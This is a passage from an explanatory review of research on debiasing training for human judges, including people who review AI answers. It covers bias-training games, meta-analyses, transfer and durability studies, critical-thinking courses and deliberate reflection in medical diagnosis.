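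A method that helps one person may not help a panel. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* reanalysed several of these datasets and compared the error of a whole crowd's first estimates with that of its second estimates. Simply estimating again made almost no difference. Second estimates under the dialectical instruction were worse on average, apparently because they were more biased. A panel's average already cancels much of the noise, so extra bias harms its estimate more than it harms one person's. A panel that averaged both rounds would lose less accuracy than one that used only the second.

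## What debiasing training teaches and how much it helps

The Good Judgment Project's course prepared people for one kind of question. Other courses teach about biases in general, usually in an hour or less.

### The parts of a course

IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for two of the best-documented debiasing courses. IARPA's *Sirius* describes the programme behind them, which aimed to create computer games that teach people to recognise and reduce biases common in intelligence analysis.

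*The Use of Theory in Designing a Serious Game* (Barton, Symborski and colleagues, 2016) describes one of these games in detail. The player runs a news blog with a friend, Terry, and investigates a mystery with her. Terry mentions that she spends about 30 hours a month on Facebook on her phone. She asks whether the average user spends more or less time than that, and then asks for the number of hours. The right answer was 11, and the closer the player's answer is to 30, the more anchoring the game records.

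A review follows each of the game's three episodes. In the first review, an expert defines each bias in a short video. The player then watches the Facebook scene again, learns whether their answer may have shown bias, and gets advice on avoiding it. After that, the player answers practice questions in the same format and gets immediate feedback.

The course therefore combines definitions, examples, personal feedback, practice and a strategy. Only the strategy is an instruction about how to think, and it differs from bias to bias. The table covers this game and an earlier one. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested both.

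| Bias | What players learn to do | Type of lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Look for evidence against an idea; when testing a cause, keep everything else the same | Instructed reflection and a rule of logic |
| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and neglecting the situation) | Ask what in the situation could explain the behaviour | Instructed reflection |
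| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) | Compare how biased they thought they were with how biased their answers were | Feedback |
| Anchoring | Consider information other than the anchor, and adjust further from it than seems necessary | Instructed reflection |
| Projection (overestimating how far others share one's views) | Consider other people's points of view | Instructed reflection |
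| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it seems) | Use base rates and sample sizes; remember that two things together are never likelier than one of them alone | Rules of statistics and logic |

A rule can show that an answer is wrong whatever the facts are. For example, in one scene, players guess what the villain is up to. It is a mistake to think he is more likely to be involved in two particular activities than in one of them, because whenever he is involved in both, he is also involved in that one.

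Base rates are less simple. In another scene, 70% of the tenants in a building go to a cheap gym, 10% go to an expensive one and 20% stay at home. A new tenant, Mary, is stylish and loves museums. Players who send her to the expensive gym have neglected the base rate, according to the game. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she chooses the expensive gym over the cheap one are

(10 / 70) × L

where L is how many times more common Mary's description is among members of the expensive gym than among members of the cheap one. The expensive gym is the better guess only if L is greater than 7. The game's answer is probably right, but a player who learns only to choose the biggest percentage will go wrong whenever the description is strong evidence.

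The lessons in reflection leave even more to the player's judgment. Players learn from the advice on anchoring which way to adjust an estimate but not how far, so they may overcorrect. The advice is also based partly on the selective accessibility theory, which later experiments mostly failed to support.

Learning a rule may make reflection unnecessary. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) concluded that short training that explains the logic behind base-rate and conjunction problems makes people's first, intuitive answers more logical, so trained people would have less to correct.

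### Games against videos

Morewedge and colleagues compared each game with a video about the same three biases. The videos took 30 minutes and gave definitions, acted examples and strategies. The games took about an hour and added practice and personal feedback.

In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed the laboratory session; 160 played the game and 83 watched the video. In the second, 156 people played the other game and 82 watched the other video. The researchers randomly assigned people to a game or a video and tested them before the training, immediately afterwards, and again online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. About four-fifths completed the last test. Scores ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (only biased answers).

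The first game reduced the overall bias score by 46% immediately and by 35% after eight weeks, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. The second game reduced it by 32% immediately and by 24% after 12 weeks, compared with 26% and 19% for the video. Even the better game left more than half of the measured bias in place. The next table gives the improvement for each bias as a d value. Morewedge and colleagues calculated these values in a way that makes them unsuitable for comparison with those from most other studies.

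| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, at follow-up | Video, immediately | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

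(The first experiment covered the first three biases and the second experiment the other three.)

The games had a significant and lasting advantage over the videos for the first three biases and for projection. They had no advantage for anchoring, and their advantage for representativeness had disappeared after 12 weeks. One possible explanation is that people can learn a statistical rule by watching but need practice to change how they reflect. Anchoring doesn't fit that explanation, because players learned to counter it by reflecting and the video still worked as well as the game.

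The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. At first, the videos taught this better than the games. In the first experiment, knowledge scores rose from about 35 out of 100 to 69 after the video and 59 after the game. Yet people who had played the game gave fewer biased answers than those who had watched the video. An organisation that tests its staff on the names of biases after a course could easily choose the less effective course.

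Practice and feedback may not explain the games' advantage, because the games also took twice as long. Length may not have mattered much, since the half of the players in the first experiment who played only the first of the three levels did not improve significantly less than the others. But Dunbar and Schuetzler (2017) found that longer and repeated play of a similar game reduced bias more. In *Game-based Training to Mitigate Three Forms of Cognitive Bias* (Clegg, Martey and colleagues, 2014), 335 students played another team's game once, played it twice, or watched a video. The game was more effective than the video. Playing again after seven to ten days made no difference to scores on the immediate test but improved scores eight weeks later.

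The main weakness of Morewedge and colleagues' experiments is that they had no untrained comparison group, so people may have improved partly because they had seen similar questions before. The confirmation bias test contained six kinds of problem, and the first game taught only three of them, including Lord, Lepper and Preston's task of choosing questions to ask a stranger. Immediately after the game, people had improved about as much on the kinds it didn't teach (d = 0.79) as on those it did (d = 0.78). After eight weeks, the improvement was 0.65 on the untaught kinds and 0.24 on the taught ones, but the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for people's scores before training.

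Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalised. But familiarity with the test would also help people with every kind of problem, taught or not. An untrained group could have shown how much of the improvement was due to familiarity. Familiarity can't explain why the games worked better than the videos, however, because both groups took the same tests.

That comparison between randomly assigned groups is the most reliable result, and it can be converted into ordinary units. For the second experiment, Barton and colleagues give the game's advantage over the video as d = 0.24 immediately and 0.14 after 12 weeks. They divided the test statistic t by the square root of its degrees of freedom, which is too small for a comparison of two separate groups. The usual formula is

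d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With t = 3.67 and groups of 156 and 82, the immediate advantage is about 0.5 standard deviations. The same formula gives about 0.3 after 12 weeks. For the first experiment, it gives 1.1 immediately and 0.5 after eight weeks. These figures are somewhat too high, because the tests adjusted for people's scores before training, which removed part of the spread.

### The average effect across trials

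Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, looked for every randomised trial of debiasing training in education and found 54, with 10,941 participants. They combined 160 results from 41 of these trials to test whether training made people commit fewer biases. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

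If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of trained people do better than the average untrained person, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The ends of the interval correspond to 56% and 65%. If, as before, untrained reviewers overrate fluent answers by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a course with this effect would reduce the average bias to 9.4 points.

The confidence interval describes the average course, and individual courses may do much better or worse. It also doesn't account for flaws in the trials. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means a risk that the way researchers ran or reported the trial distorted its result.

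The reviewers found that some biases, including representativeness, seemed hard to reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a summary by two of the reviewers, says that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". Overconfidence, however, responded well to training with good feedback. Swaryandini's explanation, reported in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), is that people seldom hear that they were wrong and remember the times they were right, so accurate feedback gives them information they lacked.

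Courses that covered several biases worked better than courses on one, and games worked better than lectures. Michael Noetel, another of the reviewers, told EducationHQ that the ordinary university lecture was close to the worst method, because students make no judgments and so get no feedback. Noetel thought the game format mattered less than making many judgments and finding out whether they were right.

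These comparisons between methods are weaker evidence than the average effect. Trials weren't randomly assigned to use games or lectures, so those using games may also have had different participants, tests and control groups. Still, randomized comparisons of games with videos point in the same direction. The timing of feedback may matter less. The reviewers stress immediate feedback in their summary, but Dunbar and Schuetzler found no significant difference between immediate and delayed feedback.

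### Training national risk analysts

Students may have more to learn from debiasing training than people who judge evidence for a living. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 71 experts who assess the risk of disasters such as floods, pandemics and wars for an unnamed European country. The 56 who completed both tests were 50% to 60% of the country's national risk analysts. For comparison, the researchers also trained 118 master's students in risk-related programmes, of whom 116 completed both tests.

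Participants first answered questions that measured confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. Some questions concerned national risks, such as terrorism or nuclear safety, and others did not. Participants then had about 40 minutes of training, in which they heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through Carter Racing, a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards, they answered a second set of similar questions. Half received the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain an improvement.

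Confirmation bias fell significantly, and by a similar amount in both groups. The size of the effect, as the researchers report it, is a partial η² of 0.109, which means that the training accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores that the analysis had not already attributed to something else. Expressed in the same way as Morewedge and colleagues' results, this is a d of about 0.35, close to the 0.38 for their video and far below the 1.09 for their game. (Heerma van Voss and colleagues also report values of 0.38 and 0.22 from a second analysis. Those values appear to show how well people's first scores predicted their second scores, not how far the scores fell.)

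After training, the analysts' average answers were still biased on at least 35% of the questions and the students' on at least 45%. As in the Pittsburgh experiments, there was no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants also took the second test right after a case about confirmation bias, so they were almost certainly thinking of it.

Before training, the analysts had less confirmation bias than the students. The researchers expected this only on questions about risk, but the analysts were less biased on the other questions too. One objection to debiasing courses is that people can think critically about a subject only if they know a lot about it, as the educational psychologist John Sweller argues in a quote published by EducationHQ. If so, the analysts should have had no advantage on unfamiliar subjects. However, people who already reason well may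 be more likely to become analysts, and the analysts were 20 years older on average. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, but they could not control for every other difference between the groups.

The training also slightly reduced the bias blind spot, but people who became more willing to admit that they were biased did not show a larger fall in confirmation bias. Like the earlier results on awareness, this suggests that a course should not spend much time persuading people that they are biased.

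### Why single studies report larger effects

The d values for the games look several times as large as the pooled effect of 0.26. Much of the difference may come from the way researchers calculated them. Reviewers usually base g on the spread of people's scores, but Morewedge and colleagues divided the average change in score by the spread of the changes. If the scores have the same standard deviation s before and after training, and r is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the changes is

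s × √(2(1 − r))

Suppose a course lowers the average bias score by 8 points, the standard deviation of scores (s) is 10, and the correlation between scores before and after the course (r) is 0.8. Dividing 8 by s gives an effect size of 0.8, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the changes, which is 6.3, gives 1.26. If a course improved everyone's score by exactly one point, the second measure would be infinite because the changes would not vary. In the second experiment, the game reduced bias by 32% and the video by 26%, yet their overall d values were 1.74 and 1.75.

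Tests that closely match the lessons also make a course look better. In Clegg and colleagues' game, a picture of a pair of scales reminds players to balance evidence for and against an idea. In the test, students read about a decision, such as whether to take a trip abroad, and rated the importance of six questions they might ask, three that could support their choice and three that could count against it. The bias score was the difference between the average ratings of the two kinds. A student who remembered the scales and gave all six questions the same rating would score zero, even if they never looked for contrary evidence before booking a real trip.

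An independent group tested Clegg and colleagues' game with its own questions, which the game's developers had not seen, and confirmed the main findings. Similarity between the training and the test questions therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. But Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that few researchers have checked whether training helps with problems unlike those in the course.

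Small samples and selective publication can exaggerate effects further. If a course has a true effect of 0.26 and many trials each compare 20 trained people with 20 untrained people, the estimates will vary widely by chance. Only estimates of about 0.64 or more in the course's favour will be statistically significant, and about one trial in eight will produce one. If journals publish only those trials, the published effects will be at least two and a half times the true one. With 200 people in each group, an effect of 0.20 is enough for significance, so publishing only significant results would exaggerate the effect much less.

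Publication bias is a poor explanation of Morewedge and colleagues' results, because they told their sponsor the sample sizes in advance and independent analysts checked the data. It is a more serious problem for the literature as a whole, where Swaryandini and colleagues found some risk of it. Even an effect of 0.26 may therefore be too high for the average course.

A good course may do better than the average of 0.26, because that average includes lectures as well as games. The best evidence is that after two or three months, people who had played the games still outperformed those who had watched the videos by roughly 0.3 to 0.5, even though the videos covered the same biases and probably had some effect themselves.

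## Whether trained skills transfer to new problems and last

The game players whose advantage lasted for months showed it on questionnaires that resembled their lessons. Decisions at work are a harder test.

### Kinds of transfer

Suppose a reviewer of AI answers takes a course on confirmation bias and practises by choosing questions that would reveal whether a stranger is an extravert. An easy test of the training uses another stranger and another trait. A harder test changes the format, perhaps by asking the reviewer to plan an experiment. The hardest test comes weeks later at work, when the reviewer must decide whether to approve a persuasive answer. Nobody mentions bias, and the reviewer doesn't know they are being tested.

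Psychologists call success with the other stranger near transfer and success at work far transfer. Axt and To make a similar distinction between training that carries over to similar instances of a judgment and training that generalises to related judgments. Success on the experiment falls in between. Morewedge and colleagues found this intermediate transfer when their players improved on formats the game had not taught, but those players knew they were taking a test.

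### Where transfer can fail

To use a strategy at work, the reviewer must notice that the situation calls for it, recall it, and carry it out. The chance of doing all of this is

P(use) = P(notice) × P(recall, having noticed) × P(carry out, having recalled)

Suppose the three chances are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, which are invented figures. The reviewer then uses the strategy 17% of the time. A test that makes its subject obvious raises the chance of noticing from 0.3 to 1, so the reviewer uses the strategy 56% of the time. The same course could therefore look successful on a test but rarely affect the reviewer's work.

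Daniel Kahneman thought the main obstacle was noticing when to use a trained strategy. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), he said that very long training might help people to cue their own reasoning, but that "the world doesn't provide cues". People can also forget the strategy. Carrying it out often takes knowledge that a course on bias doesn't teach. For example, a reviewer who remembers to look for evidence against a medical answer may not know enough medicine to find any.

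### How few studies have looked

Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for studies of whether debiasing lasts and transfers. They counted a study as evidence of lasting improvement only if it measured bias at least 14 days after the training. Evidence of transfer had to come from real behaviour in a different and realistic setting, where participants did not know what the researchers were measuring. Testing people on new items of the same type did not count, nor did asking them how they would behave.

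The search found 52 different articles, and 12 qualified. All 12 measured whether the improvement lasted, but only one also measured transfer. The reviewers excluded another six because they tested only near transfer.

Most of the 12 studies found less bias at the last test, usually after eight or 12 weeks, and games generally reduced bias more than videos did. But 11 of the 12 tested games or videos, many came from the IARPA programme, and several evaluated the same game. Korteling and colleagues also dismissed the results on anchoring, including those from Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment, because people's answers to the different anchoring questions were too inconsistent with each other to measure a single tendency.

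One of the 12, an independent evaluation of the games by Rhodes and colleagues, had the untrained comparison group that Morewedge and colleagues' experiments lacked. Some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. They were also less biased eight weeks later but improved less than people who had played the games, so practice with the test explains only part of the improvement after training. In a second experiment, no game did better after 12 weeks than a video about the same biases.

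*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) was the only one of the 12 studies that didn't use a game or video. Some participants learned to recognise the same statistical error in different situations, while others learned what the biases were and how to counter them. Four weeks later, 58% of the first group and 32% of the second said they remembered deciding something differently because of the training. Korteling and colleagues did not accept this as evidence of transfer, because people may misremember why they made a decision or say what the researchers hope to hear.

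The reviewers concluded that there is too little evidence that debiasing training substantially improves decisions in real life. However, their search covered only papers with "debiasing" or "bias mitigation" in the title or abstract, and they excluded research that taught better reasoning without measuring a named bias. That ruled out a 1991 study by Fong and Nisbett on immediate and delayed transfer of statistical training. The reviewers acknowledged finding relevant studies that contained none of the expected keywords.

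### A business case that never mentioned bias

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) was the only study of transfer that met the criteria. HEC Paris, a French business school, offered 318 graduate students a free session, telling students it could improve their managerial decisions, and 316 accepted. They spent 80 to 100 minutes on the game from Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment.

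In one of their ordinary courses, the students also worked through a version of Carter Racing, a case based on the Challenger launch. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing carried a large, certain cost, and racing looked profitable if the engine was unlikely to fail. One graph plotted past engine failures against temperature and showed no clear pattern. A second graph, with a different scale, plotted the races without engine failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature. A student who already favoured racing might find nothing alarming in the first graph and stop there.

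The syllabus did not mention the case, and different teachers ran the game and the case. The game sessions took place over 20 days, so some students played before they worked on the case and others afterwards. Sellier and colleagues excluded 26 students who might have already known the case, leaving 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students (p = 0.022). The difference was 13.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 24 points).

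Published figures for this result differ. The original paper reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, and its authors repeated this in 2024. But 13.4 is 19% of 72.2, and the journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%. Korteling and colleagues used the correct figure but misread it as meaning that only 19% of the students showed transfer. The figures imply that about 72 of every 100 students would race without training, and that training would change the decisions of about 13 of those 72.

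The effect can be put on the same scale as other training results. The odds of racing were 2.60 among untrained students and 1.43 among trained ones, a ratio of 0.549. A standard conversion gives

d = −ln(0.549) × √3 / π = 0.33

This is close to the average of 0.26 across trials of debiasing courses. After the case, most of the students also filled in questionnaires on the two other biases the game covers, and the trained students did better by 0.50 and 0.63. The game may therefore have helped less with the disguised problem than with a recognisable test, but the comparison is rough because it involves different biases.

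### Objections to the racing study

Students chose their own sessions rather than being randomly assigned to train before or after the case, so more capable students may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a three-question test of reflective thinking (2.44 against 2.18), either because they were already more reflective or because the game made them more reflective.

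Sellier and colleagues replied that training still had a significant effect after they controlled for scores on that test, grades, work experience, gender and English, and when they added admission-test scores for the students who had them. They also compared only students who had played shortly before or after the case, since these students should differ less from each other.

| Students included | Number | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
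|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Played within 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Played within 2 days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Played within 1 day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

If early and late players differed in ability, the gap should have shrunk as their dates came closer together. It grew, which is a good argument against that explanation, but the smallest comparison is fragile. Its percentages imply only 14 untrained students, two of whom withdrew. If one more had withdrawn, the difference would not have been significant. The groups in the table also overlap, so they are not separate confirmations.

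The study is weaker evidence about durability than it seems. Of the trained students, 125 had played at most 11 days before the case and 57 had played 43 to 52 days before. The share who raced was 56.8% in the recent group and 63.2% in the earlier one. Because this difference was not significant, Sellier and colleagues concluded that the effect had not weakened. But with so few students, the data are compatible with a racing rate in the earlier group anywhere from 9 points lower to 22 points higher than in the recent group. The earlier group also did not differ significantly from the untrained students.

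The earlier group also lacked a proper comparison. All the training sessions took place within 20 days, so any class that worked on the case at least 43 days after some of its members had trained did so after the sessions had ended. The only untrained students in such a class were the few who had missed their session. Most of the untrained students therefore came from other classes, and the published analyses do not control for degree programme.

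The training may also have made students more cautious rather than less biased. Withdrawing was both the correct and the safe choice, and trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues replied that training still affected the choice when they controlled for confidence (p = 0.047). But a person can be confident in a cautious choice, so confidence is a poor measure of caution.

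The students' written justifications don't show whether training improved their reasoning or only made them more cautious. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07) but not significantly more against it (1.23 against 1.08). They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the decisive evidence. A student who had fully applied the lesson would have looked for evidence against racing and found the danger of the cold. A general reluctance to argue for the bold option explains these results at least as well as better reasoning does. As the researchers acknowledged, students wrote the arguments to justify their choice, so the arguments may not reflect how they made it. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have separated caution from better reasoning.

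The researchers had not preregistered the study, which measured a single decision in a classroom exercise. In 2024, Sellier and colleagues noted that the evidence was limited to one field experiment and called for replications in other domains.

### A semester of critical thinking

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied much longer training. Two university classes spent a semester learning five rules, along with other material:

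- Do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore costs that nobody can recover (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with the best alternative (its opportunity cost).
- Do not expect independent chance events to even out, which is the gambler's fallacy.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students had committed to the rule, they spent the rest of the semester on harder cases, with problems for different rules mixed together. A student might rely on their politics to judge whether the death penalty deters crime, for example. If they didn't notice that they were making the same mistake as in the chocolate case, the teacher would remind them of it. This gave students a great deal of practice in noticing when a rule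 applies, which the game players practiced only briefly.

The comparison group took other introductory philosophy classes. Altogether, 397 students answered the same questions at the start and end of the semester. In one question, crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. Students rated how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). A low rating was correct, because crime might have fallen anyway. Sixteen months after the semester, 94 of the students, including 28 who had been trained, answered new questions about the same rules.

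| Rule | Rating at end of semester, trained and untrained | d | Rating 16 months later, trained and untrained | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 2.73 and 4.65 | 1.29 | 3.39 and 4.98 | 0.97 |
| Regression | 2.04 and 4.96 | 2.08 | 3.18 and 4.25 | 0.64 |
| Sunk costs | 1.41 and 5.55 | 2.80 | 1.86 and 4.17 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity costs | 2.24 and 5.65 | 1.98 | 2.32 and 4.95 | 1.52 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.15 and 2.66 | 0.28 | 1.86 and 2.52 | 0.36 |

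(Each d compares the two groups at that test alone.)

Bishop and colleagues calculated their d values differently from those in the table. For the four rules on which training worked, they report 0.91 to 2.01 at the end of the semester and 0.83 to 1.06 for the students who stayed until the follow-up. The second range combines all three tests, including the one at the end of the semester, so it does not measure the gap that remained after 16 months. By the ordinary measure in the table, that gap was still above 0.80 for three rules but had fallen to 0.64 for regression.

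Training produced no significant gain on the gambler's fallacy. Both groups had rated that argument close to 2 before the semester began, so there was little error to remove.

An earlier study by the same researchers, with 395 students, found the same pattern up to 19 weeks after the class. These effects are among the largest and longest-lasting in research on debiasing, but a semester of teaching takes far more time than an hour-long game.

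### How students joined, and how close the tests were to the lessons

Students chose their own classes, and those who chose critical thinking may have been more motivated to reason well. This self-selection is unlikely to explain the results at the end of the semester, because the two groups gave similar ratings at the start and only the trained group's ratings changed. It is a bigger concern at the follow-up, when about three-quarters of each group did not respond. The students who did respond may have been those who remembered the course best. The trained students who responded had also been less prone to the sunk cost error before the course (4.79, against 5.59 in the other group), so training cannot explain the whole gap on that rule.

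Bishop and colleagues checked whether training had merely made students dismissive. They added a question that repeated the Moldovan example but said that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without the law, which makes the conclusion more reasonable. Trained students lowered their rating of the original argument from 4.34 to 2.73, but their rating of the stronger one only from 4.21 to 3.97. They could apparently tell the two arguments apart, an ability the racing study did not test.

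Trained students later showed signs of excessive doubt. At 16 months, they rated a sound argument about choosing the best of several health plans 5.57, while the others rated it 6.27. The researchers suggest that this difference might reflect unwarranted scepticism or healthy humility. It looks more like a small overcorrection, since the facts in the question clearly supported the conclusion.

The tests were close to the lessons in most other respects. Every test presented facts and a conclusion and asked whether the facts supported it, which prompted students to look for a fault in the reasoning. There was only one question per rule. One of the researchers had taught the trained classes, so a survey from the researchers might have reminded former students of the course. The follow-up therefore shows that people can apply a rule to new examples more than a year later when someone asks them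 to evaluate an argument, but not that they ignore sunk costs when deciding whether to abandon their own projects.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The positive results and the sceptical review conflict less than they seem to. By the review's criteria, Bishop and colleagues' study would count as evidence that debiasing lasts, but not that it transfers. Its follow-up is longer than the 12-week maximum in the earlier studies and meets Korteling and colleagues' call for follow-ups of at least a year. The evidence for transfer to a disguised problem is still the racing study.

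Sellier and colleagues describe earlier research in which training often failed to carry over to new problems unless it was extensive or people knew that someone was testing them. The critical-thinking course was extensive, and its students knew they were answering a reasoning test. The racing study met neither condition, so its result is more surprising than the others and needs replication more.

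The kind of bias may matter too. Bishop and colleagues chose biases that people can avoid by following a simple rule. Once someone sees that an argument relies on a sunk cost, they know what is wrong with it. Confirmation bias is harder to avoid, because people who realize they should look for contrary evidence still have to find it. Korteling and colleagues argue that some biases, including anchoring and hindsight bias, result from how the brain links information, and that training can therefore hardly remove them. None of these studies tests that theory. A test would require teaching people about both kinds of bias equally well and comparing the results.

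Korteling and colleagues also suspect that the racing students learned only a "trick": to look for evidence against a hypothesis when they are given one to test. This does not fit the students' justifications well, since trained students gave few extra arguments against racing. Even if they did learn only a trick, it would still be valuable if people remembered to use it on an unfamiliar problem. The more serious worry is that it would not reduce other forms of confirmation bias, such as remembering mainly the evidence that supports one's view.

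A better test would randomly assign people to training dates, then slip prepared problems into their normal work months later. The obvious answer should be right in some of these problems, so that greater caution alone would not raise the score. Korteling and colleagues think it more promising to change the conditions in which people decide, for example with checklists. People who must complete a checklist at each decision don't have to remember to use a strategy or recall what it is, so they only have to carry it out.

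## Reflection instructions for clinicians, forensic assessors and courts

Medical researchers have tested a procedure much like such a checklist. Doctors, forensic assessors and judges are a useful comparison for overseers because they too judge one case after another under time pressure and often never learn whether they were right.

### Deliberate reflection, step by step

Sílvia Mamede, who studies medical education in Rotterdam, developed a procedure called deliberate reflection with her colleagues. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the steps:

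1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. Return to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings one would expect if it were right but that are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Suppose a patient has had diarrhoea for months, has lost weight and has an itchy, blistering rash on both elbows. The doctor first writes down inflammatory bowel disease. The diarrhoea and weight loss support it, but the rash fits poorly, and the disease often causes blood in the stool, which this patient doesn't have. The doctor then considers coeliac disease, which can explain all three findings, and ranks it first. A doctor who doesn't know that coeliac disease can cause such a rash could complete every step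 and still keep the wrong diagnosis.

### Early results with residents

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) asked 42 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) to diagnose 16 written cases, some by quick pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection helped only on the complex cases, according to *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018).

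*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) reports an experiment on whether reflection counters availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, perhaps because the doctor has just seen a similar patient. First, 36 residents judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these lookalikes and 2.19 on the others, so the earlier cases had apparently misled them. When they reconsidered the lookalikes using deliberate reflection, their score rose to 2.03.

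First-year residents showed no such bias and did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases. Reflection still raised their score on the lookalikes from 2.03 to 2.31. It may therefore correct ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by bias, which is useful in a hospital but makes it harder to say that reflection removes bias.

The bias doesn't always appear. Other researchers used the same method with 117 residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, and the earlier cases had no significant effect. Reflection also doesn't always correct the errors the bias causes. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection failed to correct some of the misdiagnoses.

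### The procedure or just a second look?

All 36 residents in the 2010 experiment used the procedure, so the experiment can't rule out that rereading the cases would have helped them as much. In an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that Mamede's team had not considered the extra time reflection takes.

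A later experiment by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, *Think Twice*, addresses part of this objection. It recruited 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. They diagnosed eight difficult cases and returned to each one before giving a final diagnosis. One group received no instructions for this second look. The other groups had to list findings that supported their first diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both. A score of 1 would mean that every diagnosis was correct.

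| Task during the second look | Accuracy, first diagnosis | Accuracy, final diagnosis | Time on second look (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List supporting findings | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List contradicting findings | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |

Overall accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 25 cases. The gain did not differ significantly between groups, and Mamede and colleagues concluded that it did not depend on what physicians looked for. That conclusion is a little too strong, because all three groups with a task gained more than the group without one, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from writing findings down. But the experiment does not support the idea that contradicting evidence is what matters, because physicians who listed only supporting findings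 gained the most.

The physicians did not have to name alternative diagnoses, and their second look took about two minutes. In earlier studies, the full procedure took five to seven minutes per case, and accuracy on complex cases rose by at least 40% relative to its starting value. That improvement may have come from naming alternatives or from the extra time.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) controlled for the passage of time. In the study, 61 final-year medical students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 pictures of skin lesions. For the next three and a half minutes, one group reflected on the lesion and considered two alternatives, while the other looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

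The reflection group started ahead, and its accuracy rose by 3.8 points, from 46.0% to 49.7%, while the puzzle group's fell by 2.1 points, from 40.5% to 38.4%. The benefit of about 6 points, or less than one picture in 12, was statistically significant, but the researchers had assigned whole classes alternately to the two conditions instead of randomizing students. The puzzle also controlled only for elapsed time. Students who reflected spent longer thinking about the lesion, which might have helped even without a set procedure.

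Reflection did not significantly reduce these students' overconfidence. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 15 points, compared with 20 in the puzzle group. On the harder pictures, both groups were overconfident by more than 35 points. Koriat and colleagues had found that writing down contrary reasons improved calibration on trivia questions, but the same kind of task did not do so here.

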